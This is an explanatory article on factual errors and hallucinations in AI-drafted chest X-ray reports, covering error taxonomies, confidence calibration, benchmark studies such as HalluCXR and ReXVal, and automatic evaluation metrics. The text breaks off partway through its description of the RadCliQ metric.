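# Factual errors in AI-generated radiology reports, and the calibration and reranking methods meant to reduce them

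## How a model writes a radiology report

In a radiology report, a radiologist, a physician who specializes in reading medical images, records what a scan shows and what it probably means. Vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text, can now write a first version, called a draft report until a radiologist approves it. Researchers usually judge a draft against a reference report, the one a radiologist wrote for the same exam.

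Drafts are fluent but often wrong. They omit findings that are visible in the image and include hallucinations, which are statements that neither the image nor the clinical information given to the model supports. *RadFlag* (Zhang, Sambara and colleagues, 2024) estimates that around 40% of sentences are hallucinated, even for strong models of that year. Because the prose is fluent, a false finding looks just like a true one. *Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) notes that AI output of this kind feeds into decisions about biopsy, cancer staging and treatment. According to *Process Reward Models for Sentence-Level Verification of LVLM Radiology Reports* (Thomas, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a single sentence that misstates whether a patient has a pneumothorax (air trapped around a lung) can lead to a wrong diagnosis and to delayed or incorrect treatment.

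Most of the evidence concerns chest X-rays, which *MIMIC-CXR* (Johnson, Pollard and colleagues, 2019) describes as the most common imaging study in the world. These results may not hold for CT or MRI, where a single exam can contain hundreds of images.

### The parts of a report, and what the radiologist knows

A chest X-ray report typically has five parts. The indication gives the reason for the exam, such as a cough or a suspected infection. The technique section records which views the staff took and sometimes how the patient was positioned. The comparison section lists the earlier exams the radiologist consulted. The findings section describes the observations, including normal ones, in phrases such as "hazy opacity at the right lung base." The impression condenses the findings into an interpretation, such as "probable pneumonia."

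Radiologists don't always follow this outline. *CheXpert Plus* (Chambon, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2024) sorted 187,711 reports from Stanford into as many as eleven sections, because radiologists had not used the headings consistently. Nearly every report had an impression, but only about a quarter had a separate findings section. Most models nonetheless write the findings. *Reporting Practice Matters* (Jeong, Li and colleagues, 2026) counted 29 models on ReXrank, a public leaderboard for report generation, that write only the findings and 9 that write both the findings and the impression.

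A radiologist can use more than a single image to write a report. At the Boston hospital that Johnson and colleagues describe, radiologists could read a short text on the patient's condition and the reason for the exam, compare the new image with older ones, and adjust how pixel values map to shades of grey. A model receives only the inputs its developers provide, which often exclude any prior exam (an earlier image or report of the same patient). Jeong and colleagues tested nine open models using only material from the current exam.

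*MAIRA-2* (Bannur, Bouzid et al., 2024), which describes a chest X-ray model from Microsoft, explains what each input contributes. The lateral (side) view can reveal a small pleural effusion (fluid around the lung) that the diaphragm hides from the front. The patient's position changes how an effusion or a pneumothorax looks. Without the indication, the model lacks the question the report should answer, and without a prior exam it has no basis for writing that an effusion has grown.

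A model may compare the current X-ray with an earlier exam it was never given. When Bannur and colleagues trained a version of MAIRA-2 without prior exams and comparison sections, it made such comparisons in about 75% of reports, close to the rate in the dataset as a whole. A version trained with those inputs made far fewer when they were absent. Similarly, a version trained without lateral views mentioned one at close to the background rate of 36%, while a version trained with them did so in only 5% of drafts when none was supplied. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* (2025) describes MAIRA-X, a newer model that builds on MAIRA-2 and takes the same inputs.

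### From pixels to sentences

*Semantic Consistency-Based Uncertainty Quantification for Factuality in Radiology Report Generation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) divides a report-writing model into an image encoder, a module that aligns image features with text, and a language model. MAIRA-2 is one such model.

Software first scales the X-ray and crops it to 518 by 518 pixels. The image encoder, a neural network with 87 million parameters, divides this square into a grid of 37 by 37 patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers describing its visual content. The result is 1,369 visual tokens. (A token is the unit that a language model processes; in text it is a word or a piece of one.)

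The language model cannot use these numbers directly, because it learned to process representations of words. An adapter, which in MAIRA-2 is a small four-layer network, maps the visual tokens into the same space as those word representations. *MAIRA-1* (2023) describes the same approach in the predecessor model. The prompt combines the converted tokens with the text of the indication, technique, comparison and prior report, using "N/A" for any missing section. Three images (current frontal, current lateral and prior frontal) fill 4,107 positions in the prompt.

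From this prompt a language model with 7 billion parameters writes the findings from left to right. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and the text so far. The program picks one token, appends it and repeats the step until the model produces an end marker. The probability of a whole draft with tokens w₁ to wₙ is therefore a product:

P(draft | input) = P(w₁ | input) × P(w₂ | input, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | input, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

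Once the model has written "large", everything after it depends on that word, even if it was wrong. Bannur and colleagues trained MAIRA-2 on 510,848 examples with the standard objective, which raises the probability of the token that comes next in the human-written text. A sentence can therefore receive a high probability because radiologists often write it, even if it is false for the patient being examined.

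### One image, many drafts

If the program always picked the most probable token, the same image would yield the same draft every time. Many of the methods for catching errors need several different drafts, so the program draws tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities. Temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. In the formula that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, give, the model first assigns each candidate token i a raw score uᵢ, and the temperature t divides the scores before they become probabilities:

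pᵢ = exp(uᵢ / t) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ / t)

Suppose the text so far is "Pleural effusion is" and the candidates "absent", "small" and "large" have raw scores of 2, 1 and 0. At a temperature of 1, their probabilities are 67%, 24% and 9%. At 0.5, the probability of "absent" rises to 87%, and at 0.1 it is nearly 100%. At 5, the probabilities are 40%, 33% and 27%, and the drafts will contradict each other about the effusion.

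Two cutoffs are often used with temperature. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step. Top-p sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, so it keeps fewer candidates when a few tokens hold most of the probability. Both exclude the long tail of improbable tokens that makes unrestricted sampling incoherent. Lowering the temperature gives better text but less variety.

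Sampling settings vary across radiology studies. Thomas and colleagues drew 128 drafts per exam from MAIRA-2 at temperature 1.0, with k = 50 and p = 0.9. Zhang and colleagues generated one draft at temperature 0.1 and a more varied batch for comparison, at 0.5 for the model MedVersa and 5.0 for RaDialog. They chose those two higher values by checking that the output was diverse and still sounded like a report. Temperatures are therefore hard to compare across models.

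### The public data, and why the radiologist's report became the truth

Three collections of chest X-rays recur throughout the research.

| Dataset | Origin | Images | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | One hospital in Boston, 2011–2016 | 377,110 | 227,835 |
| CheXpert Plus | Stanford Hospital, 2002–2017 | 223,228 | 187,711 |
| IU-Xray | Two hospital systems in Indiana | 7,470 | 3,955 |

MIMIC-CXR is the usual benchmark. *Automated Radiology Report Generation* (2024), a review, attributes this to its size and its official training and test sets, which let researchers compare models directly. Its 65,379 patients had about 3.5 exams each, so it also suits work on change over time. However, they all came through one emergency department, so a model's score partly reflects that hospital's patients and habits. IU-Xray is small, and researchers often use it as an outside check. Published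 figures for its size differ because, as *Automatic captioning for medical imaging (MIC)* explains, its makers collected 3,996 reports and 8,121 images but kept somewhat fewer.

In all three, radiologists had already written the reports in the course of care, so researchers got hundreds of thousands of pairs of images and text without paying anyone to read the X-rays again. The same reports are also used to evaluate the models' drafts. Jeong and colleagues note that manual review by radiologists does not scale, so automatic metrics compare each draft with its single reference report.

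Radiologists' reports are known to be an imperfect standard. Chambon and colleagues used software to extract labels for 14 categories, most of them abnormalities, from the impression sections of reports. The labels scored 0.93 on F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that penalizes both false alarms and misses, when compared with the labels of radiologists who had read only the reports, but 0.34 when compared with those of radiologists who had looked only at the images. The best labels from any part of the report reached 0.44 in the image comparison. The samples were small (339 and 154 exams), but the gap is too wide for software errors to explain. Reports omit some visible findings and can include information that isn't visible in the image, because the radiologist knew the patient's history. Johnson and colleagues removed the segment of clinical information imported from the patient's record before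 they released the text.

The style of the reference report also affects how models rank. Jeong and colleagues had a language model rewrite reference reports in other common reporting styles, and radiologists judged that 98.8% of the rewritten reports they checked kept the clinical meaning. When the rewriting only condensed the normal findings, the model that had ranked first on one metric fell to second and the third-ranked model moved to first, even though the models' drafts had not changed.

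A radiologist who reviews a draft can also judge it less harshly than a comparison with the reference report does. On one of the datasets that Bannur and colleagues used, the reference reports supported a little over 70% of MAIRA-2's sentences, while a thoracic radiologist who reviewed 20 of the drafts accepted 123 of 135 sentences without changes. The sample was small, but it suggests that a sentence can be correct even if the reference report doesn't support it. Nearly every error rate for these models measures whether the reference supports a sentence, not whether the sentence is correct.

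### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score estimates how likely a sentence or report is to be correct. Its quality depends on two separate properties, calibration and discrimination. Scores are well calibrated when they match accuracy, so that about 80% of the statements given 80% confidence are correct. They discriminate well when correct statements rank above wrong ones, regardless of the scores' exact values.

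If six of ten sentences are correct and four are wrong, a score that gives each sentence 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help find the errors. A score that gives each correct sentence 99% and each wrong one 95% ranks them perfectly, but a radiologist who took the 95% literally would approve four false statements.

Improving either calibration or discrimination does not guarantee an improvement in the other. *Truth in Contrast* (2026), which tests confidence in factual claims across many languages, reports a method that greatly improved calibration but had about the same discrimination as the strongest competing method. In languages where discrimination was weak, good calibration was of little use. A model's stated confidence can also be badly calibrated. In *HalluCXR* (2026), a test of chest X-ray interpretation, the older open model Qwen2-VL reported 100% confidence in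 89% of its responses, and 73.6% of those responses contained hallucinations.

A report can be partly right, so the definition of calibration needs adjusting for whole reports. Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, measure correctness on a scale from 0 to 1. They call a model perfectly calibrated if reports given a confidence of 0.7 have an average correctness of 0.7, and likewise at every other level. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (2024) adds a definition for single claims, because one number for a long text doesn't show which parts are doubtful. A radiologist correcting a draft needs that detail to know which sentences to check.

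### What "factual calibration" means, and what a score is for

For draft radiology reports, the relevant sense of "factual calibration" is fitting a confidence score, or a threshold on it, to measured factual correctness. The term doesn't name one established method, and similar terms have other meanings elsewhere. In *Calibrating Factual Knowledge in Pretrained Language Models* (Dong, Dai and colleagues, 2022), calibration means correcting false facts stored in a model, which involves no confidence score. In *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024), a model is calibrated if people who read its text can make well-calibrated predictions from it.

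The simplest way to use such a score is to highlight doubtful sentences so that the radiologist checks them first. If the warning is a percentage, it has to be calibrated, because the radiologist will read it as a probability. Deleting the doubtful sentences instead is mostly a bad idea, because much of what is removed is true. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues kept only the sentences with the highest confidence, the share supported by the reference reports rose from 42% to 64%, but only 53 of 6,317 sentences remained.

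A system can also use a score to withhold a whole draft, leaving the radiologist to write that report without one. When Wang and colleagues rejected the most uncertain fifth of RaDialog's drafts, the average factual score of the remaining drafts was 10% higher than that of the full set.

The remaining use is selection, where the system writes many drafts for one exam, scores them and keeps the best, as Thomas and colleagues did with their 128 drafts. Selection depends on discrimination. The radiologist never sees the scores, so they can all be far too high without doing any harm, as long as better drafts score higher.

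## What counts as a factual error in a report

Fitting a confidence score to factual correctness requires first defining what counts as an error. A generated report can include a finding that isn't there or omit one that is. It can give the wrong location, side or severity for a real finding. It can also compare the image with a prior exam that the model never received.

### The ReXVal categories

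Researchers who test an automatic metric for radiology reports usually compare it with ReXVal, a public set of radiologists' error counts. Yu, Endo and colleagues (2023), in *Radiology Report Expert Evaluation (ReXVal) Dataset*, describe how six board-certified radiologists compared 200 candidate reports with the reference reports for 50 MIMIC-CXR exams. The radiologists sorted errors into six categories:

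1. False prediction of a finding: the candidate reports pneumonia and the reference does not.
2. Omission of a finding: the reference reports a pleural effusion and the candidate leaves it out.
3. Incorrect location or position: "left" instead of "right".
4. Incorrect severity: "mild" instead of "moderate".
5. Mention of a comparison that the reference lacks: the candidate calls an opacity "improved" and the reference describes no change.
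6. Omission of a comparison: the reference says an effusion has grown and the candidate only says that there is one.

In each category they counted clinically significant and clinically insignificant errors separately, so every candidate received twelve counts from each radiologist.

ReXVal can't show how often AI systems make these errors, because its candidates are real reports of other patients, as Schwartz, Ropp and colleagues (2026) point out in *RadRef*. Yu and colleagues searched the MIMIC-CXR training set for the report that best matched each reference according to four automatic metrics, so that the radiologists had texts similar enough to compare in detail. The radiologists compared the candidates only with the reference reports, so an error in ReXVal is a disagreement between a candidate and its reference.

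Later schemes divide the errors more finely. *Radiology Report Generation Models Evaluation Dataset For Chest X-rays (RadEvalX)* has eight categories, which two radiologists applied to reports on IU-Xray exams. *Guidance in Radiology Report Summarization* (2023) separates an added finding from one that contradicts the reference, and also counts missing or added recommendations, such as one for a follow-up scan.

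The fifth ReXVal category doesn't fully cover invented comparisons because it depends on what is in the reference report, not on whether the model had a prior exam. If the radiologist had one and wrote "improved", the same word in a draft would pass even if the model had no prior exam. Radiologists' reports often contain comparisons, so some invented ones will match by luck. A reviewer therefore needs to know what the model received.

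### A sample draft

Suppose a chest X-ray shows a small right pleural effusion, an enlarged heart and no pneumothorax. The model received no prior exam. Its draft has four sentences:

| Sentence in the draft | Classification | Likely consequence |
|---|---|---|
| The heart is normal in size. | Omission of the enlarged heart | The treating doctor has less reason to consider heart failure |
| There is a small left pleural effusion. | Real finding, wrong side | Follow-up looks at the wrong side, and the next radiologist may take the right effusion for a new one |
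| There is no pneumothorax. | Correct | None |
| The right basal opacity has improved since the prior study. | Invented comparison | The doctor may believe the patient is recovering and delay treatment |

Even in this short draft, the number of errors depends on the counting rules. The effusion is one error if the reviewer pairs the left effusion in the draft with the right effusion in the image. It is two if the reviewer checks the statements separately, because the draft then contains a false left effusion and lacks a true right one. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) pairs findings before grading them, so a wrong side counts once. If the heart is "enlarged" in the reference and "normal" in the draft, that also counts as one error, because both words describe the same structure. The metric that Schwartz and colleagues built doesn't score sides, so it would not count the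 effusion as an error.

The last sentence is harder to classify because it makes two claims. Radiologists use "opacity" for any area that looks whiter than it should, and fluid at the base of the lung can cause one. A lenient reviewer could accept "right basal opacity" as a vague description of the effusion and object only to "improved". A strict reviewer would also count the phrase as a false finding, because it suggests pneumonia or collapsed lung. The draft has three errors on the lenient reading and four on the strict one.

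### How serious an error is

Most schemes judge how serious an error is by how it could affect the patient. Tanno, Barrett and colleagues (2023), in *Consensus, dissensus and synergy between clinicians and specialist foundation models*, told radiologists to call an error clinically significant if it could cause harm or influence a later decision, such as the choice of treatment. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) has a similar definition, but reserves the word "critical" for reports that contradict themselves, because these can destroy a clinician's trust.

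A simple split into significant and insignificant puts a missed life-threatening pneumothorax in the same class as a missed nodule. Baharoon, Heintz and colleagues (2026), in *CRIMSON*, worked with chest radiologists on a scale with four levels:

- Urgent findings, such as a tension pneumothorax (trapped air under pressure), have a weight of 1.
- Findings that change the patient's management without being urgent, such as a nodule or a moderate effusion, have a weight of 0.5.
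- Findings worth recording that need no action, such as an extra rib in the neck, have a weight of 0.25.
- Expected or benign findings, such as age-related wear in the spine, have a weight of 0.

The level depends on the patient. Calcium in the wall of the aorta is expected at age 75 but may require action at 25. The level can also depend on the reason for the exam. Corbière and colleagues, whose method also covers CT, rank the statement "no pulmonary embolism" as critical when the doctor ordered the scan to look for an embolism (a clot in the arteries of the lung). Omitting the statement leaves the doctor's question unanswered. If nobody had asked about a clot, the same omission would be routine.

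Radiologists often disagree about what counts as an error and how serious it is. To build a test set, Corbière and colleagues had a language model rewrite 100 CT reports and insert errors that were all meant to be clinically significant. Radiologists then logged 1,582 errors in the rewritten reports and rated only 29% of them significant. *A Multimodal AI Assistant for Longitudinal Chest X-Ray Reporting* describes a human-written report of a moderate left pneumothorax. One radiologist marked it as having a critical omission because the edge of the heart looked slightly flattened, a possible sign of tension, while two others made no changes to the report.

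The ReXVal radiologists disagreed too. *ReEvalMed* (2025) calculated how closely their error counts matched, using a correlation where 1 is perfect agreement. For the candidates chosen by one of the four metrics, the average correlation between pairs of radiologists ranged from about zero to 0.44, depending on the kind of error. An error rate from a single radiologist therefore depends partly on who that radiologist is. The radiologists recorded only counts, without explanations, so the reasons for their disagreement can't be determined.

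### Unsupported by the reference, or false to the image

A sentence can accurately describe the image even if the reference report doesn't support it, as the radiologist's review of MAIRA-2's drafts suggested. The reference report can also support a sentence that misdescribes the image.

Suppose the reference for the sample exam reads "Enlarged heart. Small right pleural effusion." It doesn't mention pneumothorax, so a strict comparison of texts would mark "There is no pneumothorax" as unsupported, although it is true. If the radiologist had overlooked the enlarged heart and written "normal heart size," the draft's false sentence about the heart would count as correct. If both reports left out the same finding, the comparison would miss the omission. Schwartz and colleagues tried to catch such omissions by scoring drafts against the image.

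Tanno and colleagues asked 16 radiologists to correct reports while looking at the X-ray, without telling them whether a radiologist or the AI system Flamingo-CXR had written each one. On abnormal exams from MIMIC-CXR, the radiologists found an average of 0.41 errors in each AI report and 0.13 in each original report. On abnormal exams from hospitals in India, they found an average of 0.12 errors in each AI report and 0.15 in each original. In both sets, about three-quarters of the errors in the originals were clinically significant. If the study had treated the original reports as correct, each of these errors could have counted against an AI report that got the finding right.

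The reviewers who checked the reports against the images saw only the frontal view and had no prior exams. When a report referred to an earlier measurement or another view, they could mark it as an incorrect finding, even though the original radiologist may have had that exam on the screen. So some of the "errors" in the human reports are probably true statements.

### Hard cases

**Negative findings that the reference leaves unsaid.** Radiologists differ in how many normal findings they list, so if a report doesn't mention pneumothorax, there usually was none. Corbière and colleagues therefore count an extra statement in the draft as an error only if it asserts an abnormality, and they don't count leaving out a routine normal statement as an error. Baharoon and colleagues exclude normal findings altogether, so that a difference in style can't change the score. As a result, their method can't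 detect a missing "no pulmonary embolism", even when the scan was done to check for one.

**Partial matches.** If the reference says "moderate effusion" and the draft says "mild effusion", the finding is right but the severity is wrong. The error is significant if the difference would change what a doctor does. Baharoon and colleagues treat "small" for "large" as significant and "small" for "tiny" as negligible. "Mild" for "moderate" falls between these, and a reviewer has to decide it case by case. They count a lung nodule measurement as significantly wrong if it is off by more than 2 mm for a nodule smaller than 6 mm, or by more than 4 mm for a larger one. Naming the wrong lung is also significant, but a slightly wrong position within the same lobe isn't.

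**Hedged wording.** "Possible pneumonia" and "pneumonia" can lead to different treatment, but researchers don't agree on how to count the difference. Schwartz and colleagues treat a hedged finding as present. *Multimodal Error Detection in Chest X-ray Reports* (2026) counts hedging as a separate error when software scores the visual evidence for a finding at 0.6 or higher but the report mentions the finding only in uncertain terms. Corbière and colleagues grade most hedges by their effect on management, but count any hedge on a critical finding as a serious error. Their rule seems the most sensible, since "possible tension pneumothorax" could delay urgent treatment. Most hedges matter much less. Certainty errors were among the most common in the CT test set, and radiologists considered most errors in that set insignificant.

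If a draft correctly reports a small nodule that the radiologist overlooked, every method that uses the radiologist's report as the reference will count the nodule as a false finding. No rule for comparing texts can fix this. When a draft reports an abnormality that the reference doesn't mention, a reviewer who has the image should check it before calling the finding a hallucination.

### Whether omissions are hallucinations

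Researchers disagree about whether "hallucination" should cover missed findings. The term is usually defined as content that the image and the clinical information do not support. This seems to cover only invented content, yet Alshahrani and Behzad, who use this definition, list missed findings among their examples. Xia, Bayerlein and colleagues (2025) prefer a narrow definition in *DREAM*, a paper on AI-processed images in nuclear medicine. They count only realistic but false abnormalities or artifacts added by the software as hallucinations, and they call the loss of a real lesion a general error.

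The argument for including omissions is strongest for images. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that when software erases a lesion, it fills the space with normal tissue that doesn't exist, so the omission is also a fabrication. Similarly, a report that says "The heart is normal in size" when it isn't both omits an abnormality and makes a false statement. A definition that excludes omissions can also favor reports that say less. An empty draft has no hallucinations, but it would be useless to a patient with a pneumothorax.

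Counting false statements and omissions separately is more useful than combining them. Software can highlight a false sentence for a radiologist to delete, but an omission leaves nothing to highlight, so someone has to go back to the image. Methods that reduce one kind of error can also increase the other, and a combined rate would hide that. Separate counts don't make omissions any less serious. A false normal statement, like the one about the heart, belongs in both counts, with a note that it is a single mistake.

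### HalluCXR's test of six models

*HalluCXR*, from May 2026, uses the broad definition of error, which includes omissions. The researchers chose 856 frontal chest X-rays from 220 MIMIC-CXR patients, ranging from normal images to ones with four or more findings. They gave each image to six models with three prompts. One asked for a description of all findings, one asked a yes/no question about a single finding, and one asked for a differential diagnosis (a list of possible explanations). This produced 15,408 responses.

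A keyword program compared every response with 12 abnormality labels that software had extracted from the radiologist's report. The program could detect only invented and missing findings. For five of the models, a language model judge then sorted the errors into eight categories and rated their severity, where 1 meant no clinical impact, 2 unnecessary follow-up, and 3 the wrong treatment or a missed finding. Only the keyword program checked GPT-5.1's responses, because GPT-5.1 served as a second judge.

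| Category | Meaning | Severity range | Errors counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | A finding that the labels and report do not contain | 1–3 | 22,560 |
| Omission | A missing finding | 1–3 | 13,542 |
| Reasoning error | An incorrect clinical inference | 2–3 | 2,921 |
| Severity distortion | A finding overstated or understated | 1–2 | 1,888 |
| Detail fabrication | Invented specifics | 1–3 | 1,311 |
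| Spatial error | Wrong side or location | 2–3 | 1,299 |
| Template overfitting | Generic text | 1–2 | 1,218 |
| Self-contradiction | Conflicting statements | 1–2 | 149 |

The scheme has no category for an invented comparison with a prior exam, so describing the opacity in the sample draft as "improved" would have to count as detail fabrication. The failure to mention the enlarged heart would be an omission, and the left effusion would be a spatial error with a severity of 2.

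The error rates were high, and they depended heavily on the prompt. These are the percentages of responses with at least one error:

| Model | All prompts | Describe all findings | Yes/no question | Severity 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP | 61.9% | 79.1% | 27.6% | 36.4% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 67.1% | 81.7% | 20.9% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71.1% | 86.9% | 29.8% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 71.2% | 95.7% | 20.8% | 43.0% |
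| InternVL2 | 76.6% | 97.2% | 33.9% | 71.4% |
| Qwen2-VL | 82.3% | 83.2% | 65.0% | 80.2% |

Only the request to describe all findings resembles report writing. The yes/no results look better than they are because "no" was the right answer to just 21% of the questions, so a model that always answered "yes" would have been wrong only about 21% of the time. LLaVA-NeXT and Gemini 3 Flash, which both answered "yes" by default, had almost exactly that error rate.

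The models tended to invent common findings and miss rare ones. The findings they most often reported when absent from the labels were lung opacity, pleural effusion and an enlarged heart, while they missed 71.2% of pneumothoraces and 75.0% of fractures. The largest share of severe errors occurred on normal X-rays. This may be partly because the models were prompted for a differential diagnosis, which involves listing possible diseases even when the image shows none.

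The human check supports the keyword results better than the severity ratings, which are best read as rough estimates. Two of the researchers, who had training in clinical informatics but were not radiologists, labeled 250 responses. The keyword program's labels closely matched theirs, with an F1 of 0.959. The language-model judge scored 0.907 on 210 responses, but it flagged 34 of the 38 responses in which the researchers had found no hallucination. The judge's severity rating was within one point of the human rating 97.1% of the time, which is a generous test on a three-point scale. For LLaVA-NeXT, the share of responses with a severe error (74.7%) is higher than the share with any error (67.1%), which is possible only because different methods produced the two figures.

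HalluCXR also tested whether voting among the six models could reduce errors. Accepting any finding that at least one model mentioned falsely reported 32.9% of absent findings and missed 12.4% of real ones. Requiring at least three models to agree cut false reports to 5.4% but raised missed findings to 53.0%. Weighting each model by its past accuracy on each finding gave 5.0% false reports and 51.9% missed findings. The paper highlights the 84.8% reduction in false reports from 32.9% to 5.0%, which is measured against the most permissive voting rule, not against a single model. The best balance, with 9.9% false reports and 35.8% missed findings, came from giving more weight to models whose stated confidence matched their accuracy. Voting also produces only a list of findings, which someone still has to turn into a report.

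Length was a simpler warning sign. Responses with errors averaged 1,297 characters, and those without averaged 402. Much of this difference reflects the prompts, because yes/no answers are short and had fewer errors. Length only weakly predicted errors among the descriptions of all findings, where a response with an error was longer than one without about 65% of the time (chance would give 50%).

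### Why published error rates differ so widely

An error rate can depend heavily on the unit counted. Three of the sample draft's four sentences contain an error, so the error rate is 75% by sentence and 100% by report. A keyword program like HalluCXR's would mark the effusion as correct, because its labels don't record sides, and it would have no label for "improved". RadFlag's estimate of around 40% is a share of sentences, while HalluCXR's figures are shares of whole responses, and a longer response has more chances to contain at least one mistake.

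The standard of comparison matters just as much. In the study by Tanno and colleagues, radiologists checked reports against the image and found a clinically significant error in 19.9% of those written by Flamingo-CXR. HalluCXR compared responses with labels from the radiologist's report and counted omissions and minor errors, and its error rates for describing an image were 79.1% or higher. Flamingo-CXR had also been trained on chest X-rays and their reports, whereas most of the models in HalluCXR were general-purpose systems, so we can't tell from these two studies how much of the gap comes from the models and how much from the way errors were counted.

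At the other extreme, *Autonomous Structuring of Radiology Reports Across Modalities at Archive Scale* (2026) found unsupported content in only 1.0% of X-ray reports and 1.5% of CT reports. A language model moved the text of existing reports into templates, and medical residents checked the result against the original text. The model did not have to interpret images, so these low rates are weak evidence of how often reports drafted from images contain errors.

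Case selection also affects error rates. Tanno and colleagues chose mostly abnormal exams, and in their Indian data the AI reports had three times as many errors on abnormal exams as on normal ones (0.12 against 0.04 per report). The same model could have a much lower error rate at a hospital where most X-rays are normal.

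## Measuring errors automatically

Automatic metrics score a draft by comparing it with the reference report. Older metrics compare words or extracted findings, while several newer ones use a language model to look for errors.

The sample draft from the previous section shows how much the choice of metric matters. Suppose the reference report reads: "The heart is enlarged. There is a small right pleural effusion. There is no pneumothorax." The draft describes the heart as normal, places the effusion on the left, correctly reports no pneumothorax, and adds that a right basal opacity has improved.

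### Word overlap

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, measures how many of a draft's words and short phrases also appear in the reference. A version called BLEU-2 counts single words and pairs of neighboring words:

BLEU-2 = b × √(p₁ × p₂)

Here p₁ is the share of the draft's words that appear in the reference, p₂ is the same share for word pairs, and b is a penalty for drafts shorter than the reference. ROUGE-L, which comes from summarization research, finds the longest sequence of words that both texts contain in the same order, with gaps allowed.

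The draft's sentence "There is a small left pleural effusion" has "left" where the reference has "right". Six of its seven words and four of its six word pairs match the reference, so it scores 0.76 on BLEU-2 and 0.86 on ROUGE-L. "A little fluid surrounds the right lung" is true, but it shares only "a" and "right" with the reference, so it scores 0 on BLEU-2 and 0.29 on ROUGE-L.

BERTScore reduces this problem by comparing embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a word's meaning in context. *Vision–language foundation models for multimodal medical image understanding and report generation*, a review, gives the example of "no pneumothorax seen" and "no evidence of collapsed lung", which can score high on BERTScore but low on BLEU. The review also warns that BERTScore can reward plausible but wrong statements. Replacing "right" with "left" changes the score very little.

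Word overlap also depends on how a hospital's radiologists write. In tests by Bannur and colleagues, MAIRA-2 scored 38.4% on ROUGE-L for MIMIC-CXR and 27.4% for IU-Xray, which was not in its training data. Yet the reference reports supported 52.9% of its sentences on MIMIC-CXR and 71.4% on IU-Xray. IU-Xray may be easier, but judged by ROUGE-L alone, the drafts would have seemed worse there.

### Comparing findings instead of words

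CheXbert F1 measures whether two reports mention the same abnormalities, regardless of wording. *CheXbert* (Smit, Jain and colleagues, 2020) trained a language model to assign 14 labels to a report. Twelve are abnormalities, one is for support devices such as tubes, and the last is "No Finding". For each of the first 13, the model chooses positive, negative, uncertain or blank (not mentioned).

To score a draft, a program labels both reports and counts the positive labels. A true positive (TP) is in both reports, a false positive (FP) only in the draft, and a false negative (FN) only in the reference:

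F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

The sample draft has one true positive (pleural effusion), one false positive (lung opacity) and one false negative (enlarged heart), so its F1 is 2 / (2 + 1 + 1) = 0.50. Correcting the effusion's side would leave the score at 0.50, because the label "pleural effusion" doesn't include side or severity. A "large" effusion would also match.

Researchers calculate the CheXbert score for a whole test set in several ways. They may use all 14 labels or only five common ones (atelectasis, enlarged heart, consolidation, edema and pleural effusion). They may also pool the counts for all findings (micro-averaging) or average the F1 scores of the individual findings (macro-averaging), which gives rare findings as much weight as common ones. These choices gave scores from 41.6% to 59.1% for the same MAIRA-2 drafts on MIMIC-CXR. *Recent advances in artificial intelligence for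 radiology report generation*, a review, notes that studies differ in these choices, so readers should be careful when comparing CheXbert scores from different papers.

The labels themselves can be wrong. On 687 MIMIC-CXR reports, CheXbert's labels matched radiologists' labels with an average F1 of 0.798, close to the 0.805 between two radiologists. But the score varied by finding, from 0.940 for atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) to 0.664 for lung lesions and 0.534 for a category of less common pleural abnormalities. *A DeepSeek-powered AI system for automated chest radiograph interpretation in clinical practice* reports that CheXbert performed unevenly on its data, and introduces a second labeling tool for that reason.

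*Ran Score* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) introduces a newer metric that covers more findings. A general language model labels 21 findings, including cavities and calcification, using instructions that radiologists helped refine. The score is the macro-averaged F1 over those labels. The model's labels reached an F1 of 0.956 against those of six radiologists, but the researchers had used the same 300 reports to refine the instructions, so the figure is probably too high. The labels record only whether a finding is present, so a left effusion would still match a right one.

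RadGraph F1 keeps more of the detail. In *RadGraph*, Jain, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) trained a model to turn a chest X-ray report into a graph. The nodes, called entities, are either anatomy or observations, and each observation is labelled definitely present, uncertain or definitely absent. The links, called relations, show that one entity is located at another, modifies it, or suggests it. In the reference report, "effusion" is an observation located at "pleural", and "right" modifies "pleural".

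*Vision-language models for medical report generation and visual question answering* explains how to turn two graphs into a score. Two entities match if they have the same text and type, and two relations match if they have the same type and connect matching entities. The program then calculates F1 separately for each and takes the average:

RadGraph F1 = (F1 for entities + F1 for relations) / 2

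Annotated by hand, the reference has 7 entities and 4 relations, and the draft has 12 entities and 8 relations. Six entities match, but one match is accidental because "right" describes the effusion in the reference and the opacity in the draft. Two relations match, "small" modifying "effusion" and "effusion" located at "pleural". The score is (0.63 + 0.33) / 2 = 0.48. If the effusion were on the correct side, one more relation would match and the score would rise to 0.57, so naming the wrong side lowers the score by less than 0.1.

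*Multi-Modal Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a version for this kind of error, which applies the same matching only to the parts of the graphs that concern left and right. RadGraph F1 also handles synonyms poorly, such as "enlarged heart" and "cardiomegaly". Another metric, RaTEScore, matches medical entities by meaning and gives more weight to those that matter most for diagnosis.

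### Predicting a radiologist's error count

RadCliQ combines several metrics to predict how many errors a radiologist would find. Its developers fitted a linear regression to the radiologists' counts in ReXVal, using four scores as inputs:

RadCliQ = c₀ + c₁ × BLEU + c₂ × BERTScore + c₃ × CheXbert similarity + c₄ × RadGraph F1

CheXbert similarity compares the labeling model's internal representations of the two reports, not its final labels. The regression sets the weights c₀ to c₄. An early version with only two inputs shows how this works:

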